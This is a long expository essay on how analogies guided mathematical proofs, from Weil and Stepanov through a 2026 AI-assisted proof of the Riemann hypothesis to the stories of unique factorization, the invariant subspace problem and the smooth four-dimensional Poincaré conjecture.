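Besides its ordinary size, every nonzero fraction has a size for each prime p, which shrinks with every factor of p in the numerator and grows with every factor of p in the denominator. By the product formula, all of these sizes multiply to 1. For example, 12/5 has ordinary size 2.4, and its size is 1/4 for the prime 2, 1/3 for the prime 3, 5 for the prime 5 and 1 for every other prime. Similarly, a nonzero ratio of polynomials has as many zeros as poles, counted with multiplicity and including any at infinity. For example, t²(t + 1)/(t + 2) has three zeros, counting the double one at t = 0 twice, and three poles, one at t = −2 and a double one at infinity.

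### Weil's proof

In March 1940 Weil wrote to his sister, the philosopher Simone Weil, from a military prison in Rouen, where he was awaiting trial for failing to report for duty. He compared his work to deciphering an inscription in three languages. One column was about number fields, another about curves over finite fields, and the third about Riemann surfaces, which are curves over the complex numbers. Weil had only fragments of each column. But geometers knew a great deal about Riemann surfaces, and he hoped to carry their results over to curves over finite fields and from there to number fields.

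The proof he announced that spring makes the first of these moves. It starts with the Frobenius map, which raises both coordinates of a point to the power q. In a field that contains the q-element field, raising to the power q leaves exactly the numbers in the smaller field unchanged. The N points to be counted are therefore the points of the curve that the map leaves fixed.

Weil then considered the surface made of all pairs (P, Q) of points on the curve. The pairs with Q = P form a curve on this surface, called the diagonal, and the pairs in which Q is the image of P under Frobenius form another. They meet at N places. Italian geometers had proved an inequality about how often curves on such a surface can meet. When one applies it to a copies of the diagonal together with b copies of the other curve, it reduces to

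ga² − (N − q − 1)ab + gqb² ≥ 0 for all whole numbers a and b, including negative ones.

If a quadratic expression like this is never negative, then (N − q − 1)² is at most 4g²q, so N differs from q + 1 by at most 2g√q. If the curve above had 11 points instead of 9, the expression would be a² − 5ab + 5b², which is −1 when a = 2 and b = 1. So no curve of genus 1 over the field with five elements has 11 points.

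In 1940 the Italian inequality was known only over the complex numbers. To transfer the argument from Riemann surfaces to finite fields, Weil had to rebuild much of algebraic geometry so that it worked over any field. He published the full proof in 1948. He also conjectured a version for equations in more variables, which Pierre Deligne finished proving in 1974.

The next transfer, to the integers, stopped at the step that constructs the surface. For a curve, the surface consists of pairs of points, and one constructs it using polynomials in two variables that share the finite field as their constants. The integers contain no field of constants, and the standard construction of pairs just gives the integers again, so there is no surface from which to derive the inequality.

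### Stepanov's proof

Stepanov's method, which needs neither the surface nor the inequality, relies on the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D roots, counting repeated ones. A polynomial vanishes to order M at a place if it and its first M − 1 derivatives are all zero there. If it does so at S places, then S × M is at most D. To show that S is small, it is therefore enough to find a nonzero polynomial of fairly low degree that vanishes to a high order at all S places.

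Take a curve y² = f(x), where f is a cubic without repeated roots and q is a large prime. Let c be (q − 1)/2. By a rule of Euler's, f(x)ᶜ is 1 if f(x) is a nonzero square and −1 if it is not a square. Let S be the number of x for which it is 1. Each of these gives two points on the curve, so the aim is to show that S is close to q/2. Stepanov looked for a polynomial of the form

f(x)ᴹ × the sum of [rⱼ(x) + sⱼ(x)·f(x)ᶜ]·x^(qj), for j from 0 to J − 1,

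where the rⱼ and sⱼ are polynomials of degree below about q/2 whose coefficients are still to be chosen.

The powers x^(qj) make this work. The derivative of x^(qj) is qj·x^(qj−1), which is zero because q equals zero in this field, so x^(qj) behaves like a constant under differentiation. Every x in the field also satisfies x^q = x, so x^(qj) equals xʲ there. The polynomial has a large degree, but at these points its value and derivatives equal the values of much simpler polynomials.

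Requiring the polynomial and its first M − 1 derivatives to vanish gives roughly Mq/2 linear equations in about Jq unknown coefficients. When there are more unknowns than equations, there is a solution with coefficients that are not all zero, so J only has to be slightly larger than M/2. The degree is then about qJ, or qM/2, and dividing by M gives S ≤ q/2 plus an error. Stepanov also had to show that the polynomial is not zero everywhere, which is why he limited the degrees of rⱼ and sⱼ.

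The error depends on M. Part of the degree is a fixed overhead of about q, which adds about q/M to the bound on S, and another part grows like M², which adds about M. If q is about 10,000, the total is about 10,000 when M is 1, which makes the bound useless, and about 200 when M is 100. The best choice of M is close to √q and gives an error close to √q.

The same argument for f(x)ᶜ = −1 shows that non-square values can't make up much more than half of the total either, which gives a lower bound for S. Applying the bound over larger and larger fields then shows that α and β have size √q, which reduces the constant to 2g. Enrico Bombieri extended the method to all curves in the early 1970s. Number theorists still use it on problems about finite fields, as in *Stepanov's method and uniform sumset estimates in arbitrary finite fields* (2026).

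For the integers, the critical step is vanishing to a high order. This requires derivatives, so it meets the same obstacle as the polynomial proof of Fermat's theorem. Any derivative that obeys the sum and product rules is 0 for every positive whole number. Applying the product rule to 1 = 1 × 1 makes the derivative of 1 twice itself, so it must be 0. Every other positive whole number is a sum of 1s, so its derivative is also 0.

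### Looking for the missing geometry

Most people who wanted to carry a proof over to the integers started from Weil's. His proof explained the bound geometrically, and the same geometry had led to Deligne's theorem.

One idea was to find a set of constants for the integers that would play the role a finite field plays for a curve. The field with one element became a candidate in the 1990s. If the integers were a curve over it, one could form the surface of pairs of points on that curve and look for an inequality like Castelnuovo and Severi's. Some of the many theories of this object capture real patterns in algebra and combinatorics, but none has produced a surface on which Weil's argument works.

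Christopher Deninger proposed replacing the Frobenius map with a flow on some space. The primes would correspond to closed orbits of the flow, with the orbit for p taking time ln(p). The exact formula for counting primes would then follow from a general theorem about flows, and the Riemann hypothesis from a positivity property like the one in Weil's proof. Deninger worked out in detail which properties the space and its associated algebra would need, but nobody has constructed a space that has them all.

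In work published in 1999, Alain Connes constructed a space that combines the ordinary size of numbers with their p-adic size for every prime p. The zeros of ζ appear in it as missing lines in a spectrum. Connes showed that the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a certain formula on this space, but the formula was as hard to prove as the hypothesis itself.

Connes was still making progress in 2026. Weil had shown that the hypothesis is equivalent to a certain quadratic form never being negative. The survey *The Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) uses a version of this form with only the five primes below 13 to approximate the first 50 zeros, with errors ranging from about 10⁻⁵⁵ to about 0.001. Connes also proves that all the approximate zeros lie exactly on the line with real part 1/2. Showing that they converge to the true zeros as more primes are added would prove the hypothesis. This is much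 closer to a strategy than anything the field with one element has provided, but the whole difficulty could easily lie in proving convergence.

### What experts expected in 2026

Other mathematicians worked directly on the zeros, without any geometry. Brian Conrey showed in 1989 that more than two fifths of them lie on the line. In August 2026, a preprint by Alpöge and Furman, cited in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026), raised this to more than two thirds. Such results still allow a zero anywhere between the line and the edge of the strip.

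According to Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the number theorist and Fields medalist Terence Tao said in March 2026 that a problem of this kind would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected. It adds that in October Tao still thought that the problem was beyond AI and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Forecasters on Metaculus were expecting a proof around 2035. As recently as July their forecast had been in the 2040s, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which notes that many of them are slow to update.

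On October 6 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number smaller than 1. Until then, mathematicians could only exclude zeros from a region near the edge of the strip that gets thinner higher up. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from the weaker one.

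The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". It relies in part on tools that Dunn and Radziwiłł had developed for a different problem, and Dunn had not expected to see them used in this one. On October 23, Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* quoted him as saying that it was too early to tell whether the method would help with the full hypothesis. Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis four weeks later.

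### How Alpöge and Claude found a substitute for multiplicity

OpenAI's October release also included an argument against Siegel zeros. These are hypothetical zeros, extremely close to 1, of relatives of the zeta function called L-functions. In *An experimental AI-math challenge* (2026), Tao soon invited people to explore arguments of this kind on a classical problem. Alpöge recognized OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without multiplicity (the order to which a function vanishes). This suggested that part of the method worked for whole numbers and that the missing part was the critical step.

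Alpöge writes in his announcement, much of which Mowshowitz reproduces, that he and Claude then started from a toy setting over function fields, where he had found a new and very simple proof of Weil's and Deligne's results. The proof used Fourier analysis and depended only on the sign of a certain sum. He wanted to combine it with Stepanov's idea, so he looked for a situation in number theory similar enough to the toy setting for the same tricks to work. This led to chains of theta lifts, in which each lift was meant to imitate one order of vanishing.

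Automorphic forms are functions with so many symmetries that their coefficients often carry arithmetic information. A theta lift is a standard way to turn an automorphic form for one group of symmetries into one for another group. Repeated lifts form a chain. Alpöge writes that for a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, and adds, "And yet, what else could it be?" In Stepanov's proof the best order of vanishing is about √q, so the analogy had predicted the chain's length as well as its purpose.

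Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, has written out the argument for human readers. It starts from the prime remainder, which is a weighted sum over powers of primes up to x minus the value one would expect. A zero with real part above 1/2 would repeatedly push this remainder above a ceiling of roughly 1/√x in the units of the sum. So it is enough to show that the remainder eventually stays below the ceiling, and no lower limit is needed. Liu also chooses an auxiliary prime so that zeros of other L-functions can't hide the effect.

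Liu obtains the ceiling by bounding a determinant from above and below. The determinant measures the volume of a box whose sides are automorphic forms. The chain of theta lifts gives an upper bound for the logarithm of this volume. Leaving out error terms, the bound is A − mR for each side of the box, where R is the rescaled prime remainder, m is the length of the chain and A is a normalizing constant. A separate argument gives a lower bound of A for each side. The upper bound can't be less than the lower bound, so mR can be no larger than the error terms. Dividing by m gives the ceiling for R.

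Liu takes m to be the smallest power of 2 that is at least √x, which is 1,024 when x is a million. In Stepanov's proof, the number of places times the order of vanishing is at most the degree, while in Liu's argument the prime remainder times the length of the chain is at most an error. Both arguments count the quantity being bounded many times against a fixed upper bound, and the square root in the result comes from the number of repetitions. The product formula stops the determinant from being too small, so it plays the same role as the rule about zeros and poles does for polynomials.

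Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the two bounds. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes the proof as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate uses Galois representations, which describe the symmetries of solutions to equations, and bounds from several other parts of number theory. On the day of the announcement, Tao wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems linking Galois representations to automorphic forms. Torres reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026) that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio likewise said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

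### From computer code to a written proof

Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An accompanying four-page note explains the idea but does not contain the argument. The code also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which concerns primes in progressions such as 1, 5, 9, 13, ... *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) describes how volunteers rebuilt the code on their own machines. Within a day, the organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

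At that point nobody could explain the whole proof. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this included Alpöge, who wrote openly that he had not mastered large parts of it. Alpöge had a prose draft of more than 250,000 pages, but he chose not to publish it.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, soon shortened the proof to about 76,000 lines and posted it on November 25. Michael Rubinstein had already written a 265-page guide for the zeta function, which he describes on the page *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen assumptions, which it does not prove. Liu's account follows Sernau's version in about 700 pages, proving everything from the published literature without depending on the code. On November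 29 Liu and the company AxiomMath separately posted extensions to the zeta functions of two large families of number fields.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a much shorter derivation, dated December 2, but leaves out the arithmetic bound that makes up most of the work. Mathematicians now have a short explanation of why the bound is enough, but only a very long proof that it holds.

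### What the analogy contributed

Artin's 1921 guess was correct, and so was the version mathematicians had always expected for whole numbers. Knowing this did little to help anyone find a proof. Hasse, Weil, Stepanov and Deligne made it more reasonable to believe the original hypothesis, but a mathematician already convinced of it in 1948 still had no way to prove it.

The proof itself is a harder test of the analogy. By Bartha's requirements, Stepanov's argument should not have transferred, because it relies on useful derivatives and whole numbers have none. It transferred once Alpöge and Claude found a repair, so a proof with a known failure at its critical step can still be adapted, though not copied. The adaptation depended on being able to state precisely what the derivatives do, which is to make the same quantity count about √x times with almost no increase in what the proof requires.

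The chain of length √x in Liu's written proof does what high multiplicity does in Stepanov's, which is evidence that the analogy is not just a story Alpöge told afterwards. The analogy specified what the parts of the proof had to do, though Claude may well have needed a wide search to find them. Zador, a neuroscientist, compares the approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. An automatic analysis of the Lean code supports part of this view. It found steps from 12 of 35 mathematical fields, more than in any of the four other proofs Zador examined. Alpöge also credits Claude with dozens of ideas that he had not foreseen.

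It's harder to say whether people were wrong to spend so much effort on the missing geometry. The proof that succeeded does not use a field with one element, a flow or Connes's space, but those routes may still work, and the work on them produced mathematics of independent value. Its success shows that the most illuminating proof in the source domain need not be the easiest to transfer. Transferring Weil's argument required a new kind of space before any of it could begin, while transferring Stepanov's required a substitute for one operation, and the counting around that operation had a close counterpart among the whole numbers.

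The substitute also depended on other mathematics that had to be developed first. Weil laid the foundations for theta lifts in 1964, but the modern theory came later, as did much of what is known about the Galois representations in the proof. Someone who set out in 1969 to adapt Stepanov's argument would have chosen the right route and identified the right obstacle, but would have lacked most of the tools to overcome it.

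## Analogies that misled mathematicians

Alpöge and Claude knew which step of Stepanov's proof had no counterpart for whole numbers, and they found a substitute for it. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without noticing that it too relied on a step that did not carry over. In two other cases, invariant subspaces and the Poincaré conjecture, mathematicians knew that the old proofs did not carry over, but many still hoped that the results would. Counterexamples to both appeared in December 2026.

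### Unique factorization

Lamé presented his proof to the Paris Academy of Sciences on March 1, 1847. Lenstra (1979), in *Euclidean Number Fields 1*, sets out the argument. Let n be an odd prime, and let ζ be a complex number other than 1 with ζⁿ = 1. Then xⁿ + yⁿ splits into n factors, and Fermat's equation becomes

(x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y)…(x + ζⁿ⁻¹y) = zⁿ.

The factors are cyclotomic integers, which are sums of powers of ζ with whole-number coefficients. Lamé then applied a rule from ordinary arithmetic. If two positive whole numbers share no prime factor and their product is an nth power, then each is an nth power. For example, 4 × 9 = 6², and both 4 and 9 are squares. The rule holds here because every prime in 6² occurs an even number of times, and all its copies must lie in either 4 or 9.

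This reasoning assumes that a number has only one factorization into primes. The assumption fails for the numbers a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers:

6 = 2 · 3 = (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5).

None of these four factors can be factored further. The norm of a + b√−5 is a² + 5b², and the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The four factors have norms 4, 9, 6 and 6, so a proper factor of any of them would have norm 2 or 3, but a² + 5b² is never 2 or 3.

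Lamé's rule fails here too. The numbers 2 + √−5 and 2 − √−5 share no factor and their product is 3², but neither is a square, because its square root would have norm 3. Stammbach's *Die eindeutige Primfaktorzerlegung* (2009) uses this example against a passage in Euler's 1770 algebra textbook that relied on nearly the same rule.

For ordinary integers, unique factorization follows from division with remainder. Dividing 1 + √−5 by 2 gives ½ + ½√−5. Any way of rounding the two coefficients to whole numbers leaves a remainder with norm at least 6, which is more than the divisor's norm of 4. With √−1 in place of √−5, rounding to the nearest whole number leaves an error of at most ½ in each coefficient, so the remainder has at most half the divisor's norm and the usual proof works.

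Joseph Liouville spoke directly after Lamé and asked whether the proof had a gap, since nobody had shown that cyclotomic integers factor uniquely. He also raised the problem of units, which are numbers that divide 1. Because −1 is a unit, −4 × −9 can equal 6² though neither −4 nor −9 is the square of an integer. Cyclotomic integers have many more units than 1 and −1, including ζ + 1/ζ. Lamé's proof relied on working out which numbers ζ + 1/ζ divides, but a unit divides all of them, so Lenstra concludes that the proof would have failed even if unique factorization were true.

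Several members of the Academy tried to fill the gap. Two weeks later Pierre Wantzel described division with remainder for n = 3 and n = 4, and said it was easy to see that the same method works for every n. His argument relied on a certain norm being below 1 whenever the coefficients lie between 0 and 1. This is already false for n = 4, where coefficients of 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.62. Cauchy pointed out that the method did not generalize, then spent months trying to prove the general claim another way. He handled eleven values of n, the largest of them 15, and found arguments that convinced him the claim held for large n too. Liouville was more careful, and according to Stammbach he had written in his notebook by about March 13 that 13 · 13 = (4 + 3√−17)(4 − 3√−17).

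### Kummer's repair

Ernst Kummer had already made a similar mistake and corrected it. In April 1844 he sent the Berlin Academy a paper about the cyclotomic integers for an odd prime λ, claiming that every prime number that leaves remainder 1 on division by λ is the norm of one of them. (The norm of a cyclotomic integer is the product of the λ − 1 numbers you get by replacing ζ in it with ζ, ζ², …, ζ^(λ−1).) Carl Jacobi had the printing stopped. Stammbach finds that Kummer had tacitly used unique factorization in several places, while Lenstra describes a different error. Gotthold Eisenstein wrote at the time that the principle Kummer needed is "totally false", though it seems quite evident.

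Kummer then checked cases by hand and found that the claim holds for every such prime below 1,000 when λ is 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 or 19. It fails when λ = 23, because 47 is not the norm of any cyclotomic integer. For this λ, four times a norm is always a square plus 23 times a square. But 4 × 47 = 188 doesn't have that form, since subtracting 0, 23 or 92 leaves 188, 165 or 96, none of which is a square. The same test shows that 139 is not a norm. However, *Cyclotomic Integers* (2006) shows, in a calculation taken from Kummer, that 1 − ζ + ζ²¹ has norm 47 × 139. This number can't be factored further, since a proper factor would have norm 47 or 139. It divides the product 47 × 139 but divides neither 47 nor 139, so unique factorization fails.

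Small cases were a poor guide. In the 1970s Masley and Montgomery determined every n for which the cyclotomic integers factor uniquely. The only odd primes on their list are 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19, so anyone testing the odd primes in order would have found unique factorization in the first seven cases and in none after that.

Liouville learned of this from a letter dated April 28, 1847. *Extract from a letter from E. E. Kummer to Joseph Liouville* (1847) reports that unique factorization does not hold in general but can be saved by introducing "ideal complex numbers". Liouville's journal soon printed Kummer's 1844 counterexample and Lamé's proof in the same issue.

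The idea is easiest to see with √−5. If there were further primes P, Q and R with 2 = P², 3 = QR, 1 + √−5 = PQ and 1 − √−5 = PR, then both factorizations of 6 would be groupings of the single factorization P²QR. No numbers of the form a + b√−5 can be P, Q or R, but we can still define what it means for them to divide such a number. The test for R is to replace √−5 with 1 and take the remainder on division by 3. A number counts as divisible by R if the result is 0. The replacement preserves sums and products because 1² and −5 leave the same remainder. For example, 1 − √−5 becomes 0 and 1 + √−5 becomes 2, so R divides only the former. Replacing √−5 with −1 instead gives the test for Q.

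In *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers* (2011), Lemmermeyer traces such substitutions to lectures Jacobi gave in 1836 and 1837. According to *Fragments of a History of the Concept of Ideal* (2023), Kummer wanted a theory of divisibility identical to that of the ordinary integers. He defended ideal numbers by comparing them to imaginary numbers, which mathematicians had introduced so that polynomials would always split into linear factors. In 1871 Dedekind replaced each ideal number with the set of all the numbers it divides, called an ideal. The ideal for P consists of the numbers a + b√−5 in which a and b are both even or both odd.

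The repair also rescued part of Lamé's argument. If the factors of zⁿ share no ideal factor, each is the nth power of an ideal number, and the remaining question is when that ideal number is an actual number. Kummer sorted ideal numbers into classes, one of which contains all the actual numbers. If the nth power of an ideal number is an actual number and the prime n does not divide the number of classes, the ideal number is actual too. There are two classes for √−5, so this guarantee does not cover squares. For example, 2 + √−5 equals R², although R is not an actual number.

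In 1847 Kummer proved Fermat's theorem for every regular prime, meaning an odd prime that does not divide the number of classes of its cyclotomic integers. The prime 23 is regular because it has three classes, so the theorem holds for exponent 23 even though unique factorization fails there. The smallest odd prime that is not regular is 37. Stammbach notes that nobody had a more comprehensive result on the theorem for more than a century. Kummer regarded the theorem as a curiosity. He had developed ideal numbers mainly to extend the law of quadratic reciprocity to higher powers, and he later used them to do so.

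### Invariant subspaces

Every square matrix A of complex numbers has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector v that A only rescales, so that Av = λv for some number λ. To prove this, we subtract λ from each diagonal entry of A and take the determinant, which gives a polynomial in λ. This polynomial has a complex root. When λ equals that root, the altered matrix has determinant zero, so it sends some nonzero vector v to zero, which means Av = λv. The multiples of v form an invariant subspace, because A sends each of them to a multiple of v.

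Operators generalize matrices to infinitely many dimensions, but they generally have no determinant, so the critical step is missing. In a Hilbert space, lengths and angles behave much as they do in ordinary space. The standard example consists of the infinite sequences whose squared absolute values have a finite sum. The right shift, which turns (a₁, a₂, a₃, …) into (0, a₁, a₂, …), has no eigenvector, meaning no nonzero sequence that it only rescales. If it rescaled a sequence by λ, then λa₁ would be 0, λa₂ would be a₁, and so on, so every term would have to be 0 whether or not λ is 0.

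The shift does have invariant subspaces. One is the set of sequences that start with 0, since they still start with 0 after the shift. So although some operators in infinite dimensions have no eigenvectors, every operator might still have an invariant subspace of this kind, one other than zero and the whole space. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has such a subspace that is also closed. A bounded operator never stretches a vector by more than a fixed factor, and a closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its vectors.

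The problem would be easy if the subspace did not have to be closed. For any nonzero v, the finite linear combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on, where T is the operator, form an invariant subspace that is never the whole space. But these combinations may come arbitrarily close to every vector. *Invariant subspace problem* explains that a counterexample is an operator for which this happens for every nonzero v.

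Mathematicians repaired the analogy for compact operators, which are limits of operators with finite-dimensional output. Compact operators need not have eigenvectors either. For example, the operator that integrates a function on the interval from 0 to 1, starting at 0 and stopping at x, has none. But the functions that are zero on the first half of the interval form an invariant subspace for it. In 1954 Aronszajn and Smith published a proof that every compact operator has a nontrivial invariant subspace. They approximated the operator by matrices, each with a chain of invariant subspaces that grow by one dimension at a time. They then picked a subspace of intermediate size from each chain and took a limit. Compactness keeps the limit from shrinking to zero or filling the whole space.

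In 1973 Victor Lomonosov extended the result to any operator that commutes with a nonzero compact operator, unless it only rescales every vector. His theorem also covers any operator that commutes with one of these. For some years it seemed possible that the theorem covered every operator. In 1980 Hadwin, Nordgren, Radjavi and Rosenthal found one it did not cover, although that operator also had invariant subspaces.

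The first counterexamples, operators with no invariant subspace, were on Banach spaces, which have lengths but need not have angles. Per Enflo constructed one in the 1970s, on a space designed for the purpose, and published it in 1987. Charles Read published one in 1985 on a familiar space, the space of sequences whose absolute values have a finite sum. But in 2011 Argyros and Haydon published an infinite-dimensional Banach space on which every operator has an invariant subspace, because each is a compact operator plus a multiple of the identity.

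It was unclear what the counterexamples in Banach spaces implied for Hilbert spaces. In a Hilbert space, every closed subspace has a perpendicular complement. General Banach spaces lack this property, and the counterexamples might well have depended on its absence. Enflo, who had built the first Banach space counterexample, announced a proof in *On the Invariant Subspace Problem in Hilbert Spaces* (2023) that every bounded operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace.

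On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample that an internal Claude model had found on the Hilbert space of sequences described above. The model built the operator from small blocks that shift vectors, and coupled the blocks so that no nontrivial closed subspace is invariant. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof, ran it through three independent checkers and confirmed that the theorem concerns Hilbert spaces. Enflo's 2023 argument must therefore contain an error, and so must one that Charles Neville posted the same year.

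The answer is yes for finite dimensions above one, no for the standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, and yes for larger Hilbert spaces, in which no sequence of vectors comes arbitrarily close to every vector. The proof for these larger spaces doesn't use eigenvectors. The combinations of v, Tv, T²v and so on, together with their limits, form a closed invariant subspace, which isn't the whole space because the combinations are too few to come close to every vector.

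### The Poincaré conjecture

The n-dimensional sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the center in a space of n + 1 dimensions, so the surface of a ball is the two-dimensional sphere. A closed space has finite extent and no edge. The general Poincaré conjecture states that a closed n-dimensional space is equivalent to the n-dimensional sphere if every sphere of lower dimension inside it can shrink to a point. A doughnut's surface doesn't meet this condition, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point.

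The conjecture has two versions because "equivalent" can mean two things. Topological equivalence requires a one-to-one matching of points that is continuous in both directions. Smooth equivalence also requires the matching to be infinitely differentiable in both directions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which matches the real line with itself. It is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has no finite derivative at 0. The line is still smoothly equivalent to itself, because the matching y = x is smooth in both directions. An exotic sphere is topologically equivalent to the ordinary sphere, but no matching between them is smooth in both directions.

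| Dimension | Topological version | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | true, classical | true, classical |
| 3 | true, Perelman 2002–2003 | true, follows from the topological version |
| 4 | true, Freedman 1982 | false, OpenAI 2026 |
| 5 and 6 | true, Smale 1961 | true, Kervaire and Milnor 1963 |
| 7 | true, Smale 1961 | false, Milnor 1956 |
| 8 and above | true, Smale 1961 | usually false, but true in dimensions 12, 56 and 61 |

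John Milnor's discovery of exotic spheres in 1956 was a surprise. He built a seven-dimensional space for each odd number k and showed that all of these spaces are topological spheres. Each is the boundary of a particular eight-dimensional space. If one of them were also the standard smooth sphere, gluing a ball onto its eight-dimensional space would close that space off smoothly. A formula of Friedrich Hirzebruch's would then require (45 + 4k²)/7 to be a whole number. For k = 3 it is 81/7, so that sphere is exotic.

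Michel Kervaire and Milnor found 28 smooth versions of the sphere in dimension 7, two in dimension 8 and 992 in dimension 11, but only the ordinary one in dimension 12, counting mirror images separately. These numbers depend largely on the ways high-dimensional spheres can wrap around lower-dimensional ones, and those ways follow no simple pattern.

Stephen Smale's proof for dimensions 5 and above breaks a space into simple pieces and removes unwanted crossings between them. It removes a pair of crossings by sliding one piece across a two-dimensional disc, which must not cross itself. In five or more dimensions, a slight push separates two sheets of the disc, just as it separates two crossing lines in a room. In four dimensions, the sheets meet at isolated points, and a push only moves those points.

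Michael Freedman repaired this step in 1982 with infinite towers of discs that Andrew Casson had introduced. Each tower has the topology of a thickened disc, so Smale's strategy works again, but the towers are generally not smooth. Freedman therefore proved the topological version of the conjecture in dimension 4 but not the smooth version. Grigori Perelman's proof in dimension 3 uses a different method, Ricci flow, which evens out the curvature of a space. The proof depends on a detailed understanding of how the flow can break down in three dimensions.

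### What should one have believed about dimension four?

In 2025 the table's entry for smooth four-dimensional spaces was still blank. The conjecture was true in the two nearest dimensions on either side, but this was very weak evidence for dimension 4, because none of the methods used to prove those cases works for smooth spaces of that dimension. In dimensions 1 and 2 the result comes from complete lists of curves and surfaces, in dimension 3 from Ricci flow, and in dimensions 5 and 6 from Smale's discs together with a count that happens to give one. In the terms of Nappo and colleagues, there was little reason to believe in a common ground. The same applies to the failures in dimension 7 and above, since Milnor's argument has no obvious version for a four-dimensional sphere.

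Results within dimension 4 were better evidence. In the early 1980s, work by Freedman and Simon Donaldson led to exotic versions of ordinary four-dimensional space, and Clifford Taubes later showed that there are uncountably many. In every other dimension, ordinary space has only one smooth version. Topologists also found infinitely many smooth versions of many closed four-dimensional spaces. All this suggested that smooth equivalence is an unusually strict condition in dimension 4, and therefore that the conjecture was false.

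On the other hand, the proposed counterexamples kept failing. Sylvain Cappell and Julius Shaneson described a large family of candidates in 1976, and Selman Akbulut and Robert Gompf later showed that many of them are the ordinary sphere. But these failures were weaker evidence than they looked, because topologists had no good way to recognize an exotic four-sphere. Topologists tell spaces apart using invariants, which are quantities or algebraic objects that must be the same for equivalent spaces. The invariants that had distinguished other four-dimensional spaces relied on two-dimensional holes, and a four-sphere has none.

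A careful person should probably have stayed near even odds, leaning somewhat toward the conjecture being false. This is easier to say in hindsight, but the reasons for giving little weight to dimensions 3 and 5 were in print by 2003.

*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) recounts that mathematicians had settled the topological version of the Poincaré conjecture in every dimension by 2003, but the smooth version in dimension 4 was still open. In papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved that version in two ways. One disproof counts nonabelian monopoles, which are solutions of certain equations from physics, and OpenAI released a Lean proof of it. The other uses Khovanov homology, an invariant of knots and links, which are collections of knotted loops.

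Topologists had extended Khovanov homology from links to four-dimensional spaces by a successful analogy. Morrison (2026) describes this extension, which he developed with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich, in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* Khovanov homology assigns a set of vector spaces to each link, and a map between these vector spaces to each surface that joins two links through a fourth dimension. One can therefore take a surface in a four-dimensional space, cut out some balls, and label the link where the surface meets each ball's boundary with an element of that link's vector spaces. Treating labels as equivalent when the maps connect them gives a new invariant, the skein lasagna module.

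The critical step was to move from links in ordinary space to links in the three-dimensional sphere that bounds each ball. A strand can sweep around this sphere and return to its place, and Morrison, Walker and Wedrich had to prove that this does not change the labels. In 2024 Qiuyu Ren and Michael Willis used the invariant to distinguish two four-dimensional spaces with the same topology, so it had been tested successfully before OpenAI's model applied it to spheres.

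The skein lasagna module of the ordinary four-sphere has dimension 1. *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (杨, 2026) reports that the lead paper proves that surfaces made of pairs of parallel tori with opposite orientations give linearly independent elements of the module for the new spheres. A space of dimension 1 cannot contain two linearly independent elements, so the new spheres are exotic.

### How the three failures differ

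Lamé's argument failed because of a hidden assumption. His rule about nth powers was so familiar that he applied it without recalling its proof. Writing out the proof would have revealed the assumption, which Liouville identified during the same meeting. This kind of failure takes the least work to prevent. An analogy with a hidden assumption is also easy to mistake for a sound one, because under Bartha's requirements an assumption counts against an analogy only once somebody knows it is false.

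With invariant subspaces, everyone could see that the analogy was missing a step, because there was no determinant, but the partial repairs misled people. Each theorem about a special class of operators was correct and looked like progress toward the general result. But the proofs relied on compactness, or a link to a compact operator, which restored some of the properties lost in infinite dimensions. The theorems showed how far finite-dimensional reasoning could be extended, but gave little evidence about operators without such a link. A long list of special cases is better evidence for a general result when the cases don't share a property that makes them easier to prove.

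In the Poincaré conjecture, the source cases were true for unrelated reasons. No single argument covered dimensions 3 and 5, so there was no shared argument to extend to the smooth case in dimension 4. Unique factorization has a milder version of this problem. The cyclotomic integers for primes up to 19 share one definition, but they factor uniquely partly because they are small enough to have only one class of ideal numbers. Cauchy's successes with small n had the same cause, and he took them as support for a claim about large n, where that cause no longer applies.

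## Features that separated successful analogies from misleading ones

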